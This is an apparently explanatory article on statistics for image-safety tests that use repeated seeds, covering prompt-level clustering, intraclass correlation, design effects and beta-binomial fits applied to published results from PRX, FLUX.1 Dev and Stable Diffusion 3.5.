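# Prompt-level clustering and variance decomposition in image safety tests with repeated seeds

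## How an image safety test with repeated seeds works

An image safety test measures how often a text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written descriptions called prompts, produces pictures that break a safety policy. The tester collects prompts, generates one or more images from each, and has a classifier or a person label every image safe or unsafe. The main result is the rate of unsafe output, given as a percentage. Many tests generate several images per prompt and change only the random seed, a number that determines the random noise an image starts from.

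Images from the same prompt tend to get the same safety label, which statisticians call clustering. Because of this, a tester learns much less about how the model handles other prompts from a thousand images made with fifty prompts than from a thousand images made with a thousand prompts. Variance decomposition is used to work out how much less, by splitting the variation in the labels into a part that comes from the prompt and a part that comes from the seed.

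### From prompt and seed to image

Most recent text-to-image models are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a diffusion model as two components. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. An image decoder then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the encoded prompt, until a picture is left. The decoder learned to do this in training by separating real images from noise that had been mixed into them.

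A flow model instead learns the direction in which a noisy picture should move to become a clean one, using training examples that connect noise and image by a straight line. Generation still starts from noise and takes a few dozen steps. PRX, the model family in the running example below, is a flow model. Hugging Face's documentation page, *PRX*, lists 28 steps as the default and a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution as the source of the starting noise.

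Tang and colleagues write the model as a function $G(\text{prompt}; s, \theta)$, where $s$ is the seed and $\theta$ denotes the parameters learned in training. If only $s$ changes, the model produces another image for the same prompt.

In principle the seed controls two things: the starting noise and any fresh noise that the sampler adds along the way. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) separates them with a small swap experiment, which began an image with seed 0, switched to seed 1 partway through the 40 steps, and also did the reverse. The switch made no visible difference, whether it came early or late, so the starting noise settled the content. (The sampler in that experiment, DDIM, adds no fresh noise in its usual setting, which makes the result less surprising than it sounds.)

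A seed usually makes an image repeatable, but Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* guide warns that the same seed does not guarantee the same image, because processors differ in how they generate random numbers and the order in which they do arithmetic. The guide also explains that the software object holding the seed changes its internal state each time a script uses it, so a second image made with the same object starts from different noise. A tester who wants seed 7 to produce the same starting noise for every prompt has to reset the object before each image.

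The other settings also have to stay fixed, because a model's unsafe rate can change with them. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) tested several models at different numbers of denoising steps, using the same seeds at every setting. Almost all of its measures of unsafety rose when full-step models ran with only 16 steps. Two models with added defences against nudity also got worse at 16 steps, by about 10% on average according to NudeNet, a nudity detector.

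### How the judge labels an image

Labelling thousands of disturbing images is slow and unpleasant for people, so the judge is usually another model. LlavaGuard, the main judge in the running example, is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained it to compare an image with a written policy and return a rating (safe or unsafe), one of nine harm categories such as violence or self-harm, and a short reason. Only the rating is used to calculate the unsafe rate.

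LlavaGuard makes mistakes. Its larger version reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones) of 90.84% on held-out test images. When Helff and colleagues asked people to check its ratings on a wider range of images, the reviewers agreed with 88% of them.

Changing the judge can change the result far more than any of the statistical refinements that follow. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) gave the same 10,000 images from one model to four judges. LlavaGuard flagged 16.6% of them as unsafe, ShieldGemma 19.3%, and LlamaGuard and the Stable Diffusion safety checker 9.2% each. These judges apply different policies with different strictness, so not all of the spread is error. But a confidence interval around LlavaGuard's rate covers only the random variation from sampling prompts and seeds, not whether LlavaGuard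 was the right judge.

### The table of zeros and ones

Suppose a test has $n$ prompts and $m$ seeds for each. The labels fill a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Write $y_{ij} = 1$ if the judge labels the image from prompt $i$ and seed $j$ unsafe, and $y_{ij} = 0$ if it labels the image safe. The unsafe rate is the share of ones in the whole table:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_{ij}$$

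Each row also has a per-prompt rate $p_i$, the probability that prompt $i$ yields an unsafe image on a fresh seed. The tester cannot observe $p_i$ directly, but can estimate it with the share of ones in row $i$. This estimate is rough when there are few seeds.

The prompt collection released with *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) lists, for each prompt, the percentage of inappropriate images among 10 generated by Stable Diffusion. It labels a prompt "hard" if at least half of its images were inappropriate. With 10 images, the percentage changes in steps of ten points, so a prompt whose true rate is 5% will show 0% about 60% of the time.

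Some tests report a second summary of the same table, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both this share and the unsafe rate, using 10 images per prompt. For the model FLUX.1 Dev without added protection, 24.74% of images were unsafe, but 53.97% of prompts produced at least one unsafe image. Adding seeds to the same prompts can raise the second figure but never lower it, whereas the unsafe rate has no built-in tendency to rise or fall. The share of prompts therefore can't be compared directly between tests that use different numbers of seeds.

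### The naive binomial interval

Any test uses a limited number of images, so another run with different prompts or seeds would give a somewhat different rate. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimated rate over many repetitions of the test. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error, using a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repetitions.

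For zeros and ones there is a textbook recipe. A single image that is unsafe with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If $N$ images are independent, their variances add, so the average of $N$ labels has variance $p(1-p)/N$. Take the square root, put the observed rate in place of the unknown $p$, and the result is

$$SE_{\text{naive}} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \hat{p} \pm 1.96 \times SE_{\text{naive}}$$

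The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the same formula for language-model tests whose questions are drawn independently and scored right or wrong.

Adding the variances requires independent images. A tester who applies the formula to a table with repeated seeds and sets $N = nm$ treats every image as an independent trial and gets the naive binomial interval.

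### A test of 256 prompts with 16 seeds each

The running example comes from an appendix to *No Safe Dose*. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same PRX model on image collections with different amounts of unsafe material. One version, trained on no images that LlavaGuard had flagged, still produced unsafe images at a rate of 16.6% on a testbench of 10,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 9,000 were adversarial, with 1,000 aimed at each of LlavaGuard's nine harm categories, and 1,000 were harmless.

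Was that remaining 16.6% the work of a fixed group of prompts that fail every time? To find out, Friedrich and colleagues took 256 prompts from the testbench and generated 16 images from each with different seeds, 4,096 images in all. They do not state how they picked the 256. The results were as follows:

- The unsafe rate was 15.58%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.11 percentage points.
- 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe image.
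- 40% gave an unsafe image for some seeds only.
- 2% gave an unsafe image for every seed.

The three shares add up to 99% because of rounding. Only one split of the 256 prompts rounds to 57%, 40% and 2%: 147 that stayed clean, 103 mixed and 6 that failed every time. The rate of 15.58% corresponds to 638 unsafe images. The paper doesn't give these counts, but they can be calculated from its percentages. The six prompts that always failed produced 96 of the unsafe images. The mixed prompts produced the other 542, which is about a third of all the images they generated.

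Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe output from this model is due to chance at generation, not to a fixed set of prompts that always fail. They are clearly right to reject the fixed set as the explanation, since six prompts cannot produce most of the unsafe images. But the same figures show that the chance of an unsafe image varies greatly from one prompt to the next.

Where does the 1.11 come from? Put the published rate into the naive formula with $N = 4{,}096$:

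$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.1558 \times 0.8442}{4096}} = 1.96 \times 0.00567 = 0.0111$$

That is 1.11 percentage points, which matches the reported margin. Friedrich and colleagues ran the same prompts and seeds twice more with the encoded text altered, once by removing a direction they associated with unsafe content and once by removing a random direction for comparison. They report 16.82% ± 1.15 and 15.43% ± 1.11. The naive formula on 4,096 images also reproduces both of these margins to the last printed digit. So all three intervals were calculated as if the 16 images from each prompt had come from 16 unrelated prompts.

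### Why the images are not independent trials

The published shares are enough to check that treatment. Suppose every image really were an independent trial with a 15.58% chance of being unsafe, whatever its prompt. Then a prompt would stay clean over all 16 seeds with probability

$$(1 - 0.1558)^{16} \approx 0.067$$

or about 7%. Out of 256 prompts, some 17 would never give an unsafe image, and luck would move that number by about four in either direction. The test had 147. At the other end, 16 unsafe images out of 16 would be so improbable that nobody should ever expect to meet such a prompt, and the test had six.

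| Outcome over 16 seeds | Expected if all images were independent at 15.58% | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe image | about 7% of prompts | 57% |
| Unsafe for some seeds | about 93% | 40% |
| Unsafe for every seed | practically 0% | 2% |

The middle column is a calculation from the published rate, not a result in the paper. No plausible amount of bad luck closes a gap of this size. The prompts have very different per-prompt rates, and this is what ties their images together. A tester who draws a prompt from such a mixture and sees one unsafe image has learned something about the prompt, and should now expect the next seed to be unsafe with a probability well above 15.58%. (The usual measure of the tie is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the correlation between two images from one prompt.)

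Some prompts determine nearly everything in the image, while others leave much of it to the noise. Tang and colleagues compare a request for a matte orange ball in the center of a pure white background with a request for an "orange ball against white background". On their similarity scale from 0 to 1, images from the first prompt scored 0.99, and images from the second, where "orange" could also mean the fruit, scored 0.68. Presumably, changing the seed also has little effect on safety when a prompt describes a wound in detail, while a prompt that only mentions a fight may produce safe images with some seeds and unsafe images with others.

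If every prompt gave either 16 safe images or 16 unsafe ones, the 4,096 images would carry no more information than 256 images, one per prompt. The real test is less extreme, because 103 of its prompts gave both safe and unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues use the same binomial formula for their main results, which rest on 10,000 prompts with one image each. The formula is about right there, however much the prompts differ, because no two images share a prompt.

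Miller warns that when a language model is asked each question several times, a single standard error computed from the pooled answers is unreliable, because answers to the same question are not independent draws. The same warning applies to the 1.11, with prompts in place of questions and images in place of answers.

The right interval depends partly on what the tester wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a system's performance on the exact questions in a test from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two need intervals of different widths, even when the estimated rate is the same. For the 256 prompts, that rate is 15.58%.

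## Splitting the variance between prompts and seeds

If Friedrich and colleagues reran their test with 256 new prompts from the same testbench and 16 new seeds for each, the rate would probably not be 15.58% again. Part of the change would come from the prompts, because some batches of 256 contain more risky ones than others. The rest would come from the seeds, because a prompt that first gave 5 unsafe images out of 16 might now give 3 or 8. An interval for the wider set of prompts has to cover both kinds of variation, but if it is only for the original 256, it just has to cover the variation between seeds.

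The algebra that separates the two is short, because the labels are zeros and ones. It assumes that the tester draws prompts at random from the wider set and that every image starts from its own independent noise. (Using one list of seeds for all prompts can break the second assumption.)

### The two parts

Let $\mu$ be the average per-prompt rate over the wider set of prompts. It is also the chance that a random prompt with a random seed gives an unsafe image, so the variance of a single label is $\mu(1-\mu)$.

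Now fix one prompt with per-prompt rate $p$. Only the seed can vary, and the variance of the label is $p(1-p)$. Averaged over all prompts, this is

$$E[p(1-p)] = E[p] - E[p^2] = \mu - \left(\mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)\right) = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The middle step uses the definition of variance, $\mathrm{Var}(p) = E[p^2] - \mu^2$. Moving one term to the other side gives the law of total variance for a zero-one outcome:

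$$\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{E[p(1-p)]}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

The total variance depends only on the unsafe rate $\mu$, so two image models with the same rate have the same total variance, even if one fails every time on a few prompts and the other fails occasionally on every prompt. A test with one image per prompt therefore cannot separate the prompt variance from the seed variance, however many prompts it has. The tester needs at least two seeds for some of the prompts.

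Miller works out this split for a language-model test in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The mean is 1/2, so the total variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 lies between questions and 1/6 within them. Wang (2025) uses the same equation in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and calls the between-question part data variance and the within-question part prediction variance.

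### The intraclass correlation

The ICC is the between-prompt share of the total variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

In Miller's example, differences between prompts account for 1/3 of the variance. This share equals $\rho$, the correlation between the labels of two images from the same prompt. For a prompt with unsafe rate $p$, two seeds both give unsafe images with probability $p^2$, which averages to $\mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$ over all prompts. Two unrelated images would both be unsafe with probability $\mu^2$. The difference, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, is the covariance of the two labels, and dividing it by the variance of one label gives $\rho$.

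The same step leads to a plainer reading. Once a random prompt has given one unsafe image, the chance that a fresh seed on it is also unsafe is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{\mu} = \mu + \rho(1-\mu)$$

If the first image is safe, the chance that the next is unsafe is $\mu(1-\rho)$, which is exactly $\rho$ lower than the chance after an unsafe image. With the published rate of 15.58% and an ICC of 0.5, chosen purely for illustration, the next image is unsafe with probability 58% after an unsafe image and 8% after a safe one.

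### Design effect and effective sample size

Averaging over $m$ seeds shrinks the within-prompt part and leaves the between-prompt part alone. So the share of unsafe images in one row of the table has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{m} = \mu(1-\mu)\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

The unsafe rate $\hat{p}$ is the average of $n$ independent rows, so its variance is this amount divided by $n$. A little rearranging puts it in the standard form:

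$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction in front is the variance behind the naive binomial interval. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which the true variance exceeds the naive one. Standard errors grow by its square root. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of images from separate prompts that would estimate the rate equally well:

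$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho = 0$, every prompt has the same rate, the design effect is 1, and the naive interval is right. If $\rho = 1$, every prompt is either always safe or always unsafe. The design effect is then $m$, and the effective sample size is $n$, the number of prompts. For a thousand images made from fifty prompts with 20 seeds each, the formula gives:

| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size |
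|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 |

A thousand images from a thousand prompts have an effective sample size of 1,000 in every row.

In the running example, which has 16 seeds per prompt, the standard error can be at most four times the naive one, so the margin for the wider set of prompts is between the published 1.11 percentage points and 4.44. The low end is implausible because the prompts differ widely, and the high end is implausible because many prompts pass on some seeds and fail on others.

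Miller reports the size of the correction on real language-model tests, where each cluster is the set of questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the design effect was about 9. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

### Survey districts and litters of pups

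Survey statisticians met this problem when they sent interviewers to only some districts to save on travel. Neighbours resemble one another, so fifty interviews in one district provide less information than fifty spread over a country. Leslie Kish defined the design effect in a 1965 textbook, and Kish, Groves and Krotki computed it for dozens of variables in eight surveys from five countries in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975).

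The ICC in such surveys is usually between 0 and 0.2, but even a small ICC can produce a large design effect when clusters are large. With 50 interviews per district, an ICC of 0.10 gives a design effect of 5.9. Kish and colleagues recommended carrying the ICC, rather than the design effect, from one survey to the next because the design effect changes with cluster size. The same advice applies to image tests. Someone planning a test with 4 seeds can't directly use a design effect measured with 16, but can put the ICC into the formula with $m = 4$.

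A closer analogue comes from toxicology, where researchers give a chemical to pregnant animals and count malformed pups. Pups from the same litter share a mother and many genes, so they tend to be affected together. *Improving basic and translational science by accounting for litter-to-litter variation*, a paper on such animal studies, compares counting littermates to measuring blood pressure in both arms of ten people, which yields ten independent measurements, not twenty.

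Litters are a less extreme case than the arms, where $\rho$ is nearly 1. Fox, Hogan and Davis (2016), in *Dose-Response Modeling with Summary Data from Developmental Toxicity Studies*, looked for a way to analyse studies that publish only totals, without the counts for each litter. Using 19 data sets with litter counts, they estimated a cautious lower limit for the dose that causes 5% extra risk. The limit tended to come out too high when they treated every pup as independent, and came out too low when they counted each litter as a single observation. Dividing the counts by a design effect predicted from earlier studies brought the limit close to the one from the full litter data.

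For an image test, counting only prompts would be the overcautious choice. It throws away what the seeds reveal about mixed prompts.

### Five prompts worked by hand

The tester has to estimate $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. The variance of the observed row shares overestimates it, because with few seeds the shares would differ by chance even if all prompts had the same rate. The analysis-of-variance estimator subtracts this chance variation. For example, if five prompts with four seeds each have unsafe counts of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, the overall rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

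| Prompt | Unsafe images | Share | Squared distance of share from 0.25 | Squared distances of labels from own share, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| B | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| E | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 of 20 | | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two sums happen to be equal here, but they measure different things. Each one leads to a "mean square":

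$$MSB = \frac{m \times 0.75}{n-1} = \frac{4 \times 0.75}{4} = 0.75, \qquad MSW = \frac{0.75}{n(m-1)} = \frac{0.75}{15} = 0.05$$

$MSW$ estimates the within-prompt variance. $MSB$ estimates $m$ times the between-prompt variance plus the within-prompt variance, since the row shares contain some seed luck. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives the resulting estimate, which is to subtract one from the other and divide by the cluster size:

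$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(p) = \frac{MSB - MSW}{m} = \frac{0.70}{4} = 0.175, \qquad \hat{\rho} = \frac{0.175}{0.175 + 0.05} \approx 0.78$$

The estimated variance of the overall rate is $MSB/(nm) = 0.75/20 = 0.0375$, so the standard error is 19.4 percentage points. The naive formula gives $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/20}$, or 9.7 points.

The true standard error is thus twice the naive one, so the variance ratio is 4. But the design-effect formula gives $1 + 3 \times 0.78 = 3.33$. A ratio of 4 should occur only at $\rho = 1$, when all seeds of a prompt give the same result, and prompt D's results are mixed.

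The mismatch comes from the naive variance. The estimated parts add up to $0.175 + 0.05 = 0.225$, while the naive formula gives $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. The naive figure is too small because the 25% came from the same 20 labels, and labels always lie closer to their own average than to the true rate. The shortfall is exactly one part in $n_{\text{eff}}$, which here is $20/3.33 = 6$, so 0.1875 is five-sixths of 0.225. With 256 prompts and an estimated ICC that is not negative, the shortfall would be at most one part in 256, which is too small to notice.

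Dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ in $MSB$ makes the design effect match the variance ratio. The ICC becomes 0.73, and the design effect and variance ratio are both 3.2. Breen and Ermisch (2020), in *Sibling Models, Categorical Outcomes, and the Intra-Class Correlation*, identify the factor $(n-1)/n$ as the only difference between two common estimators of the ICC. However, dividing by $n$ gives a standard error of 17.3 points in the five-prompt example, which is too small, so the version with $n-1$ is better for small tests.

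Five prompts can illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to estimate an ICC. If prompt E had given 2 unsafe images instead of 4, the estimate would have dropped from 0.78 to 0.15. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that ICC estimates are often very imprecise, especially with few clusters, and recommends reporting a confidence interval for the ICC.

### Negative estimates and changing prompt mixes

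The estimated ICC can fall below zero. If each of the five prompts had given exactly one unsafe image, $MSB$ would be 0 and the estimate would be −1/3. The variance of per-prompt rates cannot be negative, so with independent seeds a negative estimate arises by chance, and it usually means that the true ICC is small or that the test is small. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations related to cardiovascular disease prevention* follows the common practice of setting such estimates to zero. That is reasonable for a single test, but a tester who averages ICC estimates across many harm categories should keep the negative values, because setting them to zero raises the average.

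Software can also report the wrong ICC for this purpose. The design-effect formula needs the ICC of the zeros and ones. In a logistic model with a random effect for each cluster, each yes-or-no outcome depends on a hidden continuous score, and the ICC usually reported is for that score. Breen and Ermisch calculated both versions for 226 pairs of British siblings, with a university degree as the outcome, and got 0.38 for the zeros and ones and 0.54 for the hidden score.

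The ICC also depends on the prompts in the test, so it can change even when the image model does not. Suppose every prompt has a failure rate of 30%, so the ICC is 0. If the tester adds an equal number of harmless prompts that never fail, the overall rate falls to 15%, the between-prompt variance rises to 0.0225, and the ICC rises to 0.18. With 16 seeds per prompt, the design effect is then 3.6.

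Friedrich and colleagues' full testbench is a mild mixture of this sort. The model from the running example gave unsafe images for 1.2% of the harmless prompts and 18.3% of the adversarial ones. From those rates, the gap between the two groups works out to only about 2% of the total variance. If the 256 prompts resemble the full testbench, nearly all of their clustering must come from differences among the adversarial prompts.

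Comparing ICCs between categories or models has the same problem. Breen and Ermisch argue that such comparisons are invalid for categorical outcomes because the total variance depends on the mean. Suppose two harm categories both have a within-prompt variance of 0.08. If the unsafe rate is 20% in one and 50% in the other, their ICCs are 0.50 and 0.68, even though the seed matters equally in both. Breen and Ermisch recommend comparing the within-cluster variance directly. Toxicologists address the problem by estimating the correlation separately for each dose because, as Fox and colleagues note, it tends to rise with the proportion of pups affected.

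### Judge errors that repeat within a prompt

The table contains the judge's labels, so the judge's mistakes affect the measured variance. Their effect on the ICC depends on whether they repeat across seeds of the same prompt.

Random judge errors lower the observed ICC because they look like variation between seeds. For example, if the true rate is 15.58%, the true ICC is an illustrative 0.5, and the judge mislabels 10% of images at random, safe and unsafe alike, the observed rate rises to 22.5% and the observed ICC falls to 0.24.

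Judging mistakes tied to a prompt's content inflate the variance between prompts. Suppose a judge mistakes red paint for blood. If a prompt about a painter in splattered overalls produces 16 harmless images, the judge flags all 16, and the recorded results are the same as for a prompt that produces real gore every time. An image model that never makes an unsafe image could even show an ICC of 1 if the judge misreads every image from the same 10 prompts out of 100 and no others. More seeds do not help, since each new image of the painter gets the same wrong label.

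An interval that accounts for clustering is still correct for the judged rate, including any repeated judging errors. But those errors can also raise the ICC, so not all of it necessarily reflects how the image model responds to prompts.

Some evidence from text suggests that such errors are large. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 responses from language models in a safety test. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the final score. Disagreements over particular responses, the counterpart of the paint problem, added 16.7%. Using more test items averages out these disagreements but not the differences in strictness. Averaging over more judges reduces both.

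The size of the problem is mostly unknown for image tests. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the unsafe rate of about 1% on harmless prompts to classifier noise. For the model in the running example, LlavaGuard flagged 12 images from 1,000 prompts. With one image per prompt, nobody can tell whether it would flag images from the same 12 prompts again or from different ones.

A tester with repeated seeds can find out by having people check a few images from each prompt that the judge flagged on every seed. The running example has six such prompts, with 96 images in total, which one person could look through in a few minutes. The 147 prompts with no flagged images also need a spot check, because a judge that overlooks some kind of harm will overlook it on all 16 seeds.

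## The beta-binomial model and the strength of clustering in published tests

The analysis-of-variance estimator requires the unsafe count for every prompt, but papers often publish only summaries. Friedrich and colleagues report an overall rate and the shares of prompts that never, sometimes or always failed. Other papers report only two numbers. To estimate an ICC from such summaries, a tester has to assume how the per-prompt rates are distributed between 0 and 1. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters and so can be fitted from two published rates.

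### The model and its two parameters

The beta-binomial model produces a test in two steps. For each prompt it draws a per-prompt rate $p$ from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both positive. Each of the prompt's $m$ images then comes out unsafe with probability $p$, independently of the others. Averaging over all possible values of $p$ gives the probability of $k$ unsafe images:

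$$P(k) = \binom{m}{k}\,\frac{B(k+\alpha,\; m-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here $B(a,b)$ is the beta function, the area under the curve $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ from 0 to 1.

The mean of the beta distribution is the unsafe rate $\mu$, and its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. Dividing that variance by the total variance $\mu(1-\mu)$ leaves a very simple ICC:

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

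The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ determines the unsafe rate, and their sum determines the strength of clustering: a smaller sum gives a higher ICC. In Miller's example, where the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, both parameters equal 1 and the formula again gives an ICC of 1/3.

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the density rises without limit as $p$ approaches 0, which means many prompts are nearly always safe. If $\beta$ is below 1, it does the same as $p$ approaches 1, and many prompts are nearly always unsafe. When both are below 1, the curve is U-shaped and few prompts have intermediate values of $p$. In this model, an ICC above 0.5 requires $\alpha+\beta$ to be below 1, so both parameters are below 1 and the curve is always U-shaped.

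The model also forecasts results for a single prompt. After $k$ unsafe images out of $m$, the prompt's rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha+k$ and $\beta+m-k$, so the next image is unsafe with probability $(\alpha+k)/(\alpha+\beta+m)$.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

A tester who has the counts $k_1, \dots, k_n$ can look for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most probable. The logarithm of their probability, without the terms that do not involve $\alpha$ or $\beta$, is

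$$\ell(\alpha,\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log B(k_i+\alpha,\; m-k_i+\beta) \;-\; n\log B(\alpha,\beta)$$

The maximum has no closed-form expression, but a standard numerical optimiser finds it quickly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit the model this way to repeated attacks on language models. If prompts have different numbers of seeds, each prompt's own number replaces $m$ in its term.

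For the five prompts with 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 unsafe images out of 4, the likelihood peaks at an ICC of about 0.7, close to the 0.73 and 0.78 from the analysis of variance. The peak is very flat, and the counts are still about three-quarters as probable at an ICC of 0.5. At an ICC of 0, they are 65 times less probable than at the peak. Five prompts are therefore enough to cast doubt on independence, but not to measure the clustering.

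Feng and colleagues warn against fitting a beta curve to the prompts' shares of unsafe images, because this treats rough shares as exact rates and can go badly wrong when there are few attempts. It also fails on any table with prompts that produced no unsafe images, since the beta density at 0 is infinite when $\alpha$ is below 1. The likelihood above has neither problem. In simulations with 159 harmful requests, its estimates were much more stable with ten attempts per request than with five, and fifty attempts did almost as well as a thousand.

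### Recovering the ICC from two published rates

Under the model, a prompt stays clean over $m$ seeds with probability

$$P(0) = \prod_{r=0}^{m-1}\frac{\beta+r}{\alpha+\beta+r}$$

Each factor is the chance that the next image is safe after $r$ safe ones in a row. At a fixed unsafe rate, stronger clustering concentrates the unsafe images in fewer prompts, so more prompts are clean. For a given rate and number of seeds, each share of clean prompts therefore corresponds to exactly one ICC. A tester can find it by trying ICC values until the model gives that share.

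The next table does this for the running example, with the unsafe rate held at 15.58% and 16 seeds per prompt.

| ICC | Prompts with no unsafe image | Prompts unsafe on every seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | practically 0% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 8% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Published | 57% | 2% |

Of the 256 prompts, 147 (57.4%) were clean, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.49, with beta-binomial parameters $\alpha \approx 0.16$ and $\beta \approx 0.87$. This ICC is calculated from the published rates, as Friedrich and colleagues do not report one.

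That calculation did not use the share of prompts that failed on every seed, so this share can serve as a check on the fit. The model predicts 1.5%, or about four prompts, and six prompts in the test failed on every seed. With four expected, chance alone produces six or more about one time in five, so the result is consistent with the beta curve.

The fitted curve is a very lopsided U. About 46% of prompts have a per-prompt rate below 1%, about 13% have a rate above one half, and only 0.3% have a rate above 99%. Most prompts that failed all 16 times could therefore probably still produce a safe image. Under the model, the next image from such a prompt has a 95% chance of being unsafe. After 16 safe images, the next has about a 0.9% chance of being unsafe. Running another 16 seeds on each of the 147 clean prompts should produce at least one unsafe image for about 15 of them.

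The published figures allow any analysis-of-variance estimate from 0.28 to 0.80, and only the assumption of a smooth curve narrows this to 0.49. The 103 mixed prompts produced 542 unsafe images, but the paper does not report how these were distributed. The estimate would be 0.28 if every mixed prompt had 5 or 6 unsafe images, and 0.80 if nearly all of them had either 1 or 15. Even if the beta curve is exactly right, sampling 256 prompts leaves a standard error of about 0.04.

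The low end is still far from 0, the value used to calculate the published ±1.11. But a list of 17 numbers, giving how many prompts had each count of unsafe images from 0 to 16, would have shown how strong the clustering was without any model.

### Two newer image models, with and without a defence

Xue and colleagues report a pair of rates for many more prompts. They used prompts from I2P, the 4,703-prompt collection released with *Safe Latent Diffusion*, and counted an image as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it. Their defence, SafeDIG, steers the model's internal activations away from harmful content during generation. They compared it with several other defences, including SAeUron, which also intervenes in the model's internal features.

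The share of prompts with at least one unsafe image is one minus the share of clean prompts, so the same search gives an ICC for each row. The values in the last column are again calculated here; the paper does not report them.

| Model and defence | Unsafe rate | Prompts with an unsafe image among 10 | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 24.74% | 53.97% | 0.50 |
| FLUX.1 Dev with SAeUron | 21.02% | 57.31% | 0.36 |
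| FLUX.1 Dev with SafeDIG | 11.51% | 38.01% | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.71% | 77.79% | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with SAeUron | 39.64% | 84.11% | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with SafeDIG | 25.69% | 55.36% | 0.50 |

Without a defence, both models have estimated ICCs close to the 0.49 of the running example, although the prompts, judges and unsafe rates all differ. This agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the two rates determine the model's two parameters and leave no data to test the fit. If we did not assume a beta distribution, the FLUX.1 Dev rates would allow any ICC from about 0.20 to 0.83.

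On both models, SAeUron lowered the unsafe rate but raised the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. The lower ICC accounts for this, because the unsafe images, though fewer in total, were spread over more prompts. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether users try a prompt once or keep trying. Feng and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in text. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another at the first attempt, but by 15 attempts it had succeeded on more of the requests.

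SafeDIG lowered both figures on both models. Since the unsafe rates changed too, the variances are more reliable to compare than the ICCs. On FLUX.1 Dev the between-prompt variance fell by nearly two-thirds, from 0.093 to 0.034, while the within-prompt variance fell by about a quarter, from 0.093 to 0.068. Under the fitted curves, SafeDIG was much better at fixing prompts that failed most of the time than at removing occasional failures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large both variances fell by a fifth to a quarter, so the ICC hardly changed.

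### Half of the variance but most of the error

For the three models without an added defence, about half of the variance comes from the prompt and half from the seed, so these figures do not support the claim that most of it comes from the prompt. Chance at generation, which Friedrich and colleagues emphasise, therefore matters a great deal for a single image.

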